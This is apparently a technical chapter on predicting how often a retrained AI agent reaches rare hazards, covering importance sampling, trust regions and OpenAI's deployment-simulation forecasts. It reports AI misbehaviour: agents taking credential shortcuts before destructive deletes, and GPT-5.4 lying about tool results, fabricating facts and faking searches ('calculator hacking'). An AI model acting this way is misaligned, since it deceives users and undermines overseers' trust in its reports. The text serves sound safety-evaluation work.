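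If the new policy makes each action on a 200-action path 2% more likely, the path becomes 1.02²⁰⁰ ≈ 52 times more likely. If it makes each action 2% less likely, the path becomes about 57 times less likely. The hazard frequency h is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that reach the hazard for the first time. So if every such path has at most 200 actions and no action anywhere becomes more than 2% more likely, h can rise at most about 52-fold. This limit holds for rare hazards too, so a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would stay below about 1 in 190.

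Reaching that maximum would require all 200 changes to be in the same direction. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which the changes are independent random fluctuations. With fluctuations of about 2% per action, its assumptions imply that roughly two thirds of 200-action paths would be between 0.72 and 1.28 times as likely as before. But training is not random in this way. If a shortcut finishes tasks faster, reinforcement learning tends to make many of its actions more likely at once.

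Cai and colleagues also measured the drift in language models. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the ratio of state frequencies is exactly the product of the earlier token ratios. During training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, the token ratios stayed fairly stable from the start of a response to the end, but their product moved further and further from 1.

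Relative changes in how often a policy visits a state matter in reinforcement learning theory. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a *distribution mismatch coefficient*, which is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the training distribution. In several of the guarantees the paper compares, the effect of fitting errors grows with this coefficient. A single state that is rare in the training distribution can make the coefficient very large if the best policy visits it much more often.

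### What a limit on each update guarantees

Many training methods limit how much one update can change the policy. The oldest of these limits is the *trust region*, which keeps the new policy within a set distance of the old one, averaged over the states the old policy visits. The usual distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities become more different.

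Constrained Policy Optimization, the method that Achiam and colleagues built on their bound, combines a trust region with an explicit limit on some expected cost. A developer could set the cost to 1 for the first arrival at a hazard and so restrict hazard frequency directly. Because the method predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's states, it can overshoot the limit. The overshoot is at most

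√(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the largest average KL divergence allowed and ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 1,400 times ε_C. A hazard frequency cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty unless the change of actions matters very little in every state. The method worked much better in simulated robot tasks than this worst case suggests, but those tasks involved costs that the robots met often enough to learn from.

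Averaging KL divergence over states is especially likely to hide changes in the frequency of rare hazards. Suppose a credential mismatch occurs in one episode in a thousand and takes up one of that episode's hundred steps. The old agent responds by searching for a token in 10% of cases, so it reaches the hazard in 1 episode in 10,000. The new agent searches for a token in 90% of cases and is identical everywhere else, so it reaches the hazard nine times as often. Yet the average KL divergence between the two agents is only about 0.00002, which is 1/500 of a limit of 0.01. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that no limit on the average divergence can control the largest divergence in any one state.

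Developers of language models more often use *clipping*, which *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises as a poor substitute for a trust region. PPO, from which GRPO takes its clipping, calculates the ratio of the new probability to the old for each token the model wrote. Once that ratio leaves a set range in the direction training favours, the token no longer pushes the policy further. According to Cai and colleagues, GRPO's range is on the order of 0.1 either side of 1. If 200 tokens in a row each became 10% more likely, the whole sequence could in principle become 190 million times more likely, so clipping sets no practical ceiling on a rare hazard's frequency.

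A newer method, GSPO, clips the geometric mean of the ratios over a whole response, with a range of about 0.0001. If a 4,096-token response stayed within that range, it could become only about 1.5 times more likely. But Cai and colleagues point out that large shifts partway through a response can cancel out by the end, and an agent may meet its hazard before they do.

Clipping also applies only to the tokens the model generated in the current batch of training data. If a hazard occurs in 1 episode in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of not containing it at all. In that case, clipping does not limit how much the probabilities of the tokens leading to the hazard change, even though updates based on other episodes can still change them.

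Li, Liu and colleagues calculated how far a prediction based on the old policy's states could be from the truth when the reward lies between 0 and 1, as a hazard frequency does. For a modern response length of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence between the policies of at most 0.0001 in every state, the classical bound on the error is 1,677. Their own tighter bounds are 8.2, or 4.1 with further information about the two policies. Even 4.1 is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1, so a meaningful guarantee at this length would need still smaller policy changes.

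Several new methods try to control the drift more directly:

- *Trust Region Masking*, from the same study, throws out a whole response if the policies differ too much at any one token.
- *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets tighter limits on early tokens, since a shift there affects everything that follows, and adds a budget for the total shift so far.
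- Cai and colleagues multiply the token ratios up to each point, take the geometric mean, and clip it more tightly later in the response.

The method from Cai and colleagues scored up to 48% higher than GRPO on mathematics and 12% higher on coding, and it avoided the collapse that eventually ended the GRPO and GSPO runs. This is good evidence that state drift harms training in practice. However, the method does not give correct hazard weights, because its geometric mean keeps training stable by discarding the size of the change. For example, it reduces a 52-fold change over 200 tokens to 1.02.

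These limits apply to a single update, but retraining may involve hundreds. A hazard that became 5% more common with each update would be about 130 times as common after 100 updates. Small updates give developers time to notice the change if they keep measuring the hazard's frequency. It is easier to watch an earlier, more common event, such as the credential mismatch, and record what each version of the agent does next, because the hazard itself seldom occurs in ordinary episodes.

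### How errors compound

A similar problem arises when a model learns by imitating a teacher, such as a human expert or a larger model. The learner trains on states that the teacher visited, then has to act in states that its own actions produce. If the learner departs from the teacher's choice with probability ε in states the teacher visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss over T steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as εT² (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*).

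One factor of T arises because the learner can make its first mistake at any of the T steps. The other arises because a mistake may take it to states the teacher never visited, where its training doesn't help and it may go wrong at every remaining step. If the learner stayed in the teacher's states, an error rate of ε = 0.001 would give an average of 0.1 mistakes per episode of T = 100 steps, but the bound allows a cost of 10.

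Ross and colleagues cite an example close to this. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and during training it always sees the correct previous item. In use it sees its own previous prediction, so one mistake leads to others. At the same error rate, their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, 47 times the number expected from the training data.

The extra cost is much lower when mistakes are recoverable. If a single wrong action, followed by the teacher's policy, never adds more than u to the total cost, the learner's extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now its error rate in the states it visits itself. u is small for a robot that drifts slightly off course and steers back, but large for a coding agent that deletes the only copy of a database, because even the teacher's policy can't undo the deletion. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, has the teacher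 label the states that the learner visits.

### Drift in language-model agents

In 2026 several groups studying *on-policy distillation* looked for this kind of drift in agents that work over many turns, each consisting of some reasoning, an action and a response from the environment. In on-policy distillation, a small student model attempts a task and a larger teacher model scores every token the student writes. The student trains on states it reaches itself, which removes the mismatch that Ross and colleagues described, but the teacher has to score tokens in states it might never have reached.

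Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, measured the teacher's *perplexity* on the student's tokens. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the text it reads, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to an average probability of about one in ten per token. The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the students were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The students did household tasks in a text-based world, elementary science experiments and online shopping, with at most 30 turns per task (15 for shopping). Under ordinary distillation, the teacher's perplexity rose from turn to turn, and further training lowered it only marginally between steps 100 and 200 of a 250-step run.

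Their method, Guided-OPD, lets the teacher take some of the turns. At the start of training the teacher takes all of them, and its share then falls to zero over the first 80% of the run. This reduced perplexity at every turn, and most of all at later turns. The students also performed better:

| Student | Average success, ordinary distillation | Average success, Guided-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 11.3% | 15.0% |
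| 1.7 billion | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 4 billion | 21.1% | 25.4% |

Withdrawing the teacher was essential. When the teacher kept a fixed share of turns throughout training, raising that share from 25% to 75% lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate from 16.1% to 14.8%, even though its partial-credit score rose. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a student with constant help spends too little time in the states its own actions lead to, and so doesn't learn to recover from mistakes.

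Rising perplexity is consistent with compounding error, but later turns may also have higher perplexity partly because they come from harder tasks. In most episodes that last 25 turns, the student has not yet succeeded.

*Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (Gui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in 456 customer-service tasks, totalling 5,856 turns, with a 4-billion-parameter student. The teacher's average log-probability for the student's tokens hardly changed over the first 13 turns. For 267 failed tasks, the paper also identified the first turn at which the student's action departed from the reference solution. After adjusting for turn number, the teacher's log-probability was slightly above average before that turn and below average afterwards. The difference was modest, at 0.30 standard deviations, but it suggests that drift begins with a particular wrong action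 rather than simply with more turns.

Other measurements conflict on the direction. *ADWIN* (2026) found that the teacher's predictions of what should come next became less certain as the student's text grew longer, while *ATOD* (2026) found a larger gap between teacher and student in early turns than in late ones. The studies used different tasks and measures, and the gap between two models can shrink even as the text becomes less familiar to both. Gui and colleagues saw something like this within single turns, where the teacher's predictions increasingly followed whatever the student had already written.

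A large gap between teacher and student does not show that the student is in danger, either. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) tested having the teacher step in where the gap was large. This rescued the task in 8.8% of cases and ruined it in 10.8%, averaged over two benchmarks.

These studies measured how unusual the student's behaviour was by the teacher's standards, not how often the student reached a hazardous situation. A student can write in a style the teacher would never use and stay safe, or write just like the teacher until it runs the command that loads the production credentials. Gui and colleagues' finding is the most useful for a developer estimating h, because it suggests looking for the first action that takes the agent off its intended route and counting how often that action occurs under each policy.

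## Estimating a new policy's hazard frequencies from an old policy's records

Limits on how far a hazard's frequency can change are usually too wide to set an importance weight. But a developer with the old agent's records can often estimate the new frequency directly, before the retrained agent has run. The main technique, *importance sampling*, weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the new agent is to produce it than the old one.

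### Reweighting recorded episodes

Let μ be the old policy and π the new one. As with a single path to the hazard, the environment's response probabilities cancel if the environment has not changed, so dividing an episode's probability under π by its probability under μ leaves

w = π(a_0|s_0)/μ(a_0|s_0) × π(a_1|s_1)/μ(a_1|s_1) × …

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s. An episode that the old agent produces with probability P_μ then counts as if it had probability P_μ · w = P_π, so the new hazard frequency is an average over the old agent's episodes:

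h(π) = E_μ[w · H].

H is 1 if the episode reaches the hazard and 0 otherwise. The developer can stop multiplying ratios once the agent first reaches the hazard, because later actions do not change H. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this *step-wise* importance sampling and notes that dropping the later ratios lowers the variance without changing the average.

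Suppose the developer has 100,000 episodes from the old coding agent, which took the shortcut half the time, and the retrained agent will take it 5% of the time. On average, the records give the following counts.

| Route | Episodes | Hazards | Ratio | Weighted hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 | 100 |
| Careful route | 50,000 | 10 | 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 | 19 |

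The weighted total is 119 hazards in 100,000 episodes, so h = 0.00119, the correct value. Real counts would vary around these averages. The variance of the weighted total is about 1,000 × 0.1² + 10 × 1.9² = 46.1, which gives a standard error of 6.8 hazards, or just under 6%. An error of that size would move the break-even loss for asking before every delete from 839 to between about 790 and 890, so it would rarely change the developer's decision. The ten careful-route hazards contribute 16% of the estimate but 78% of its variance.

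In this case the old records give a more precise estimate than an equal number of new ones. Running the retrained agent for 100,000 episodes would produce about 119 hazards and a standard error of 9%. It would take about 260,000 episodes to match the precision of the old records, because the old agent met the hazard much more often. The advantage disappears when retraining makes the agent less careful. If p rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the old records would contain only about 100 shortcut hazards, each with a weight of 10, and the standard error would be 10%, compared with 3% from running the new agent. Old records are therefore least precise when the hazard is becoming more common, which is when a mistake is most dangerous.

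### Actions the old agent never took

Importance sampling requires *coverage*, meaning that the old policy must sometimes take every action the new policy takes. If the old agent never took the shortcut, the ratio for the shortcut is 0.05/0, which is undefined, and the records contain nothing about what happens on that route.

The calculation can still produce a plausible number. All 100,000 recorded episodes follow the careful route, each with a ratio of 0.95, and about 20 of them reach the hazard. Their weighted total is 19, so the estimate is 0.00019, less than a sixth of the true value. No other calculation on the same records would recover the missing part.

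Averaging the weights of all episodes, hazardous or not, can reveal the gap. With full coverage, the average is 1. Here it is 0.95, and the missing 0.05 is the share of the new agent's episodes that have no counterpart in the records. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues handle such gaps by treating every uncovered action as leading to a final state with zero reward, which makes an estimate of reward pessimistic. A pessimistic estimate of hazard frequency needs the opposite assumption, that every uncovered episode reaches the hazard, which here gives 0.0502. From these records, we can therefore conclude only that h is between 0.00019 and 0.0502.

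Coverage hardly helps if the old agent almost never took the shortcut. If it did so once in 100,000 episodes, the ratio would be 5,000. In about 98% of such datasets, no shortcut episode would reach the hazard, and the estimate would again be close to 0.00019. In most of the others, a single episode would push the estimate above 0.05. Averaging the estimates over many datasets would give the right frequency, but a developer has only one dataset.

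Coverage also fails if the old agent is deterministic, like a language model that always writes its most likely token. Such an agent's records contain only one action per state, so reweighting them cannot show what would happen under a policy that chooses a different action.

### Many decisions in one episode

Suppose an agent works for hours and makes 20 independent choices per episode, each like the one between the shortcut and the careful route. For one choice, the mean squared ratio is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 1.9² = 1.81. For an episode of 20 choices, the mean squared weight is 1.81²⁰, or about 140,000, although the mean weight is still 1. Dividing the number of episodes by the mean squared weight roughly measures how much information they provide. By this measure, 100,000 old episodes provide less information than one episode from the new agent.

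The reason is that the two agents produce almost entirely different episodes. In 74% of its episodes, the new agent would take the shortcut at most once. The old agent, which in effect tosses a coin 20 times, does so in about 2 episodes out of 100,000. Those two episodes would have weights of about 20,000 or more, and the rest would count for almost nothing. Liu, Tang and colleagues call this growth in variance the *curse of horizon*. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This often lowers the variance but adds some bias, and in general the variance still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

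Even when the policy changes only slightly, the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the number of actions. Cai and colleagues show that if the logarithms of the action ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the product of the ratios over t actions has variance e^(tσ²) − 1. With σ = 0.02, the mean squared weight (the variance plus 1) is about 5 for a 4,096-token response, which is manageable. For a 20,000-token response it is about 3,000, so 100,000 recorded responses would be about as informative as 34 new ones.

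### Weighting states instead of episodes

Multiplying all the ratios is often unnecessary, because an agent can reach the same state in many ways. Liu, Tang and colleagues give the example of an agent walking around a circle of states. The old policy usually steps clockwise, and the new one steps counterclockwise with the same high probability. Their episodes are very different, and the variance of the episode weights grows exponentially with episode length. Yet in the long run both agents visit every state equally often. A developer who knew this could leave the states unweighted and correct only for the current action.

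The general method is to estimate the ratio of visitation distributions, r(s) = d^π(s)/d^μ(s), for each state. The new policy's distribution satisfies a balance equation:

d^π(s′) = (1 − γ) · β(s′) + γ · Σ d^π(s) · π(a|s) · T(s′|s, a).

Here β(s′) is the probability that an episode starts in s′, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum runs over all states s and actions a. In words, the visits to s′ consist of the episodes that start there and the arrivals from other states. Writing d^π as r · d^μ and π as (π/μ) · μ gives

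r(s′) · d^μ(s′) = (1 − γ) · β(s′) + γ · Σ r(s) · [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] · d^μ(s) · μ(a|s) · T(s′|s, a).

The product d^μ(s) · μ(a|s) · T(s′|s, a) is how often the old agent took action a in s and arrived in s′. The developer can count this in the records without knowing T, so only the ratios r remain unknown.

Suppose the 20 choices belong to 20 separate tasks in one session, and the agent returns to the same clean environment after each task. Every task then starts with r = 1, and r is 0.1 on the shortcut and 1.9 on the careful route. In 100,000 recorded tasks, the agent arrives at the ambiguous delete about 1,000 times by the shortcut and 10 times by the careful route. Ignoring discounting, the balance equation gives

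r = (1,000 × 0.1 + 10 × 1.9) / 1,010 = 0.118.

Multiplying by the old frequency of 0.0101 gives a hazard frequency of 0.00119 per task under the new policy, with the same 6% standard error as before. The records are therefore adequate when treated as separate tasks, although they were useless when treated as whole sessions. Because d^π counts visits rather than episodes, the developer still has to convert this result to a frequency per session. If a session has twenty independent tasks, about 2.4% of sessions will contain a hazard.

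The gain depends on the agent starting each task fresh, without credentials from earlier tasks. If it kept them, the state would have to record which ones it held, and the ratios would again depend on its earlier choices.

### How the estimators work

A developer can solve the balance equations directly when there are only a few states. With millions, most states appear in the records once or never, so the sum of arrivals at any one state is mostly noise. Liu, Tang and colleagues therefore combine states by multiplying the imbalance at each one, arrivals minus visits, by a test function f(s′) and averaging over all the records. When r is correct, this average is zero for every f. One part of the procedure searches for the f that gives the largest imbalance, and the other adjusts r to reduce it.

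They tested the method on a simulated taxi in a 5 × 5 grid with 2,000 states. Its estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the new policy, and they improved as the recorded episodes grew longer, whereas ordinary importance sampling got worse. The method's main practical requirement is the old policy's action probabilities, which a company may not have kept.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, estimate those probabilities from the records instead. Surprisingly, they prove that with enough data this is at least as accurate as using the true values. The coding example suggests why. If the old agent happened to take the shortcut 50,300 times and met 1,006 hazards there, the true ratio of 0.1 would give 100.6 weighted hazards. The observed ratio, 0.05/0.503, gives 100.0, because it corrects for the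 extra shortcut episodes that occurred by chance. The method can also pool records from several agent versions and treat them as if one average policy had produced them, so the developer doesn't need to know which version produced which record.

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, avoid the old policy's probabilities altogether. Their starting point is that if a state and action have share m in the records and share n under the new policy, the expression ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m, the ratio they want. The difficulty is the term nx, which seems to need data from the new policy. They write x as the difference between a function ν now and γ times its expected value at the next step:

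x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ · E[ν(s′, a′)], where a′ follows π.

When you add up the discounted values of x along the new agent's path, each later ν cancels the one subtracted a step earlier, leaving only the first. The average of x under the new policy therefore equals (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the start of an episode, which the developer can compute from recorded starting states and the new policy's first actions. Training ν to minimise the whole expression then yields the ratios.

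In the taxi world, where the researchers could solve both methods exactly, DualDICE was about as accurate as an older method based on the balance equation. With neural networks, DualDICE gave stable estimates on a pole-balancing task and a simulated robot arm, while the older method was erratic on the first task and learned nothing on the second. DualDICE was also more accurate when the old policy was more similar to the new one.

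*AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) returns to multiplying action ratios, but averages the products over all recorded visits to the same state. For a visit at step t, the product covers the actions before the visit and is discounted by γ^t. A network learns to predict this discounted product from the state, and multiplying its prediction by a constant gives r(s). This is ordinary regression, which is much simpler than searching for the worst test function.

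The discount also reduces the variance. If one action ratio has a mean square of m, the discounted product at step t has a mean square of (γ²m)^t, which stays bounded only when m is at most 1/γ². That limit is 1.11 at γ = 0.95 and 1.02 at γ = 0.99. The choice of route in the coding example has m = 1.81, which is above both limits.

All these methods require coverage. They differ in what else the developer must know.

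| Method | Old policy's action probabilities | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Step-wise importance sampling | Required | All actions up to the hazard |
| Liu, Tang and colleagues | Required | Single steps; starting states if γ < 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Estimated from the records | Single steps |
| DualDICE (Nachum and colleagues) | Not required | Single steps, starting states, the new policy's actions |
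| AVG-DICE (Che and colleagues) | Required | All earlier actions and the number of each step |

Che and colleagues compared several ratio estimators with *temporal-difference learning*, a simpler method that trains a network to predict future reward from each state and doesn't correct for state frequencies. On most of the simulated control tasks, most of the existing ratio estimators did worse than temporal-difference learning. AVG-DICE did best on most tasks at γ = 0.95, the value the researchers had tuned it for, but not at other values. The equivalent of temporal-difference learning for hazards is to train a network to predict the probability of reaching the hazard, then use its prediction at the start of an episode as the estimate.

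### Why training usually corrects only the actions

The same ratios appear when a developer trains a new policy on old data instead of just evaluating it. The exact update multiplies each recorded step by r(s) and by the action ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s). Off-PAC and many popular algorithms derived from it keep the action ratio but drop r(s). The action ratio takes a single division, while correcting the states exactly requires multiplying the action ratios from all earlier steps, which increases variance. When researchers designed these algorithms, they did not yet have practical estimators of r(s).

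An example from Liu, Agarwal and colleagues shows how dropping r(s) can stop learning. In state 1, going left earns 1 and going right earns ½ on average. In state 2, going left earns 0 and going right again earns ½. The policy must go left with the same probability α in both states. From the starting state, the random data-gathering policy reaches the two states equally often, but the policy being trained always goes to state 1.

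Raising α therefore helps by ½ in state 1 and hurts by ½ in state 2. With the old state frequencies, the update is

½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (0 − ½) = 0,

whatever α is. The correct ratios are r = 2 for state 1 and r = 0 for state 2, and they change the update to ½. This matches the true reward, (1 + α)/2, which rises by ½ as α goes from 0 to 1. Without the correction, a state that the new policy never visits cancels everything it could learn from the one it does visit.

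Most algorithms limit this problem by using recent data. In *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots using only data at least a certain number of episodes old. Robots trained on older data performed worse. The mismatch in states is a likely cause, but the experiment does not isolate it, because old data also contain fewer examples of the actions the current policy prefers.

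### Language models never return to a state

Because a language model's state is the whole preceding text, r(s) is the product of the earlier token ratios, called the *likelihood ratio of the prefix*. If the agent uses tools, the text also includes the tools' responses, but their probabilities cancel as long as the tools have not changed.

This removes the main advantage of weighting states. On the circle, r(s) avoids exploding variance because many paths lead to the same state. Two long conversations almost never contain the same text, so r(s) has nothing to average over and its variance explodes like that of the episode weight. A developer could define broader states, such as "production credentials loaded", but the balance equation assumes that the state includes everything relevant to what happens next, and a language model's next action may depend on any part of the conversation.

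The mismatch arises even in ordinary training. Cai and colleagues generated 1,024 responses at a time and used them for eight successive updates, so every update after the first used data from a slightly older policy. Training with the exact product of token ratios was highly unstable, and it still eventually collapsed when they removed extreme products. Training was stable only with the geometric mean and the tighter late clipping that make up their method, Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization (October 2026).

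The geometric mean discards most of the size of the change, so the weights are almost equal. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from clipping, which stops updates on responses that have drifted unusually far.

The benchmark scores fit this explanation. The new method's lead over RIPO, which uses only single-token ratios, is much smaller than its lead over GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% on four mathematics competitions with the new method and 40.5% with RIPO. On coding, the scores were 58.6% and 57.2%. Any separate benefit from correcting the states therefore appears small.

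Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) studied agents that alternate between reasoning and searching in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model and PPO, the share of valid tool calls collapsed between steps 250 and 300, and then the success rate collapsed too. Shortly before the first collapse, the ratios had become very erratic on tokens that mark the format of a tool call. These tokens matter little for reasoning, but a call can't work without them.

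Their remedy, *turn-level importance sampling*, gives all tokens in a turn the same ratio, the geometric mean of that turn's token ratios. This ratio leaves out earlier turns, so it does not correct for how the agent reached the current state. The change reduced the size of the updates by several orders of magnitude, but performance still dropped sharply at times. So they also shrink an update when clipping has removed a large part of it, a sign that the data no longer match the policy. With both changes, PPO trained without collapsing on two question-answering datasets.

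PPO with both the turn-level ratio and the shrinking step averaged 53.9% on five medical benchmarks, compared with 46.1% for the best checkpoint of Search-R1, an existing method for training search agents. GRPO with only the shrinking step averaged 55.3%, so the turn-level ratio is not essential to the improvement. Shrinking updates from mismatched data may matter more than reweighting them.

Moderate weights make it easier to train on old data, but an estimate of h must include the large weights, because they represent the episodes that are becoming more common. The estimate also requires accurate probabilities. If the old agent's recorded token probabilities were all off by 0.01% in the same direction, the weight of a 20,000-token episode would be wrong by a factor of 7.4.

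### Hazards seen only a few times

Tests of these estimators mostly measure average reward. Many steps contribute to that average, so errors in individual ratios can cancel. For example, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues used a ratio estimator to rank policies for simulated HIV treatment. Its estimates had correlations of 0.80 and 0.71 with the policies' true values on two datasets, which is high enough to pick out a strong policy. But an estimate of a rare hazard's frequency depends on the ratios at a few states that barely appear in the records, so a network has little data from which to learn those ratios.

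Even with exact ratios, the number of recorded hazards limits precision. If k hazards have equal weights, the relative standard error is about 1/√k, or 32% for ten hazards and 58% for three. In the coding example, the relative standard error is 6% for the total frequency but 32% for the careful-route part. The larger error matters if the agent handles mislabelled servers badly, since most of the information about them comes from ten episodes.

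A small sample can also make the calculated standard error too low. In 10,000 old episodes, the developer would expect 100 hazards by the shortcut and one by the careful route, with a 37% chance of seeing none by the careful route. If there were none, the estimate would be about 0.0010 with a calculated standard error of 10%, although the true standard error for samples of this size is 18%. The calculated figure is too low because it leaves out the variance from heavily weighted episodes that did not occur in the sample. The developer should therefore look for routes that the new agent favours and the records barely cover, even if no recorded hazard came from them.

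Records that contain no hazards can still give an upper limit on the new policy's hazard frequency. If there are none in 100,000 episodes, the old policy's frequency is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If the new policy makes no path to the hazard more than 1.9 times as likely, its frequency is below about 5.7 in 100,000. This limit is only as reliable as the factor of 1.9, which the developer can calculate when the agent makes one choice of route but not when it generates thousands of tokens.

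For language-model agents, the most promising approach is to weight only the decisions that affect the danger. The figures of 0.1 and 1.9 are already calculated this way, by comparing the probabilities of choosing a route and ignoring the agent's wording. This is valid if the wording does not affect the danger once the agent has chosen a route.

The developer then needs the new agent's route probability, p, and can estimate it with a short sandbox trial. In 1,000 episodes, the retrained agent would meet the ambiguous delete about once, too few times to estimate h usefully. But it would take the shortcut about 50 times, enough to estimate p to within about 14%. Multiplying p by the 2% danger from the old records gives the shortcut's contribution to h with about the same precision. If a sandbox trial is impractical, the developer can replay old conversations up to the choice of route and let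 the new model continue from there.

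## A test on deployed models: replaying old conversations with a new model

Importance sampling reweights old records to match the new policy. A simpler method is to run the new model in the old situations and accept the error that comes from reusing them. OpenAI piloted this method before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the resulting error in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

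### Regenerating the next reply

The researchers call the method *deployment simulation*. They draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with the old model. For each message, they keep only the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI does not allow, such as hateful material or help with violence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate after release.

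A prefix is a state in the sense used so far. Let d^π(s) be the share of policy π's replies that follow prefix s, and f(π, s) the probability that such a reply misbehaves. With μ as the old model and π as the new one, the simulation and the real deployment measure

forecast = Σ d^μ(s) · f(π, s), true rate = Σ d^π(s) · f(π, s).

The forecast combines the new model's failure rates with the old model's frequencies, which is the same mistake as reusing an old hazard weight for a retrained agent.

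The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. It excluded Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the main test covers ordinary chat.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results compare the April forecasts with GPT-5.4's behaviour from 7 to 21 days after release.

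### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 20 faults and three releases. The median error was 1.5-fold, so a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some much worse.

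| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means that a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. It implied that calculator hacking would fall to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's real rate, but it rose to three times that rate.

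The researchers compared simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover only nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these kinds changed by at least 1.5-fold. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed the tests, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the gap narrows to nine out of ten for simulation against seven out of ten for the existing tests.

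A cruder forecast is that every fault will stay as common as it was with the previous model. Simulation did not beat this forecast overall. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score, which measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether simulation was better). Common faults dominate this score, and simulation did worst relative to the cruder forecast on fabricated facts, where GPT-5.2's rate was nearly right. Simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9.

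Developers mostly want to know about large changes, so simulation is still worth running. But when a simulation predicts a large change, they need to know whether the change is real or an artifact of the simulation.

### Old situations or an imperfect copy

A forecast can be wrong because the new model meets different conversations from the old one, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own conversations after release. Write 5.4→5.2 for GPT-5.4's rate of a fault on GPT-5.2's prefixes and 5.4→5.4 for its rate on its own. Then

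forecast ÷ real rate = (5.4→5.2 ÷ 5.4→5.4) × (5.4→5.4 ÷ real rate).

The numerator and denominator of the first factor use the same model and test environment, so only the prefixes can make that factor differ from 1. The numerator and denominator of the second factor use the same model and mix of conversations, so any difference between them comes from the environment.

The two errors can cancel out. If a fault's rate were 30 on the old prefixes, 20 on the new ones and 30 in production, the forecast would match production even though each error was a factor of 1.5. So checking forecasts against production rates is not enough to rule out error from using old prefixes.

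For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold. The error on calculator hacking was 21-fold, and the old prefixes can account for at most a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this.

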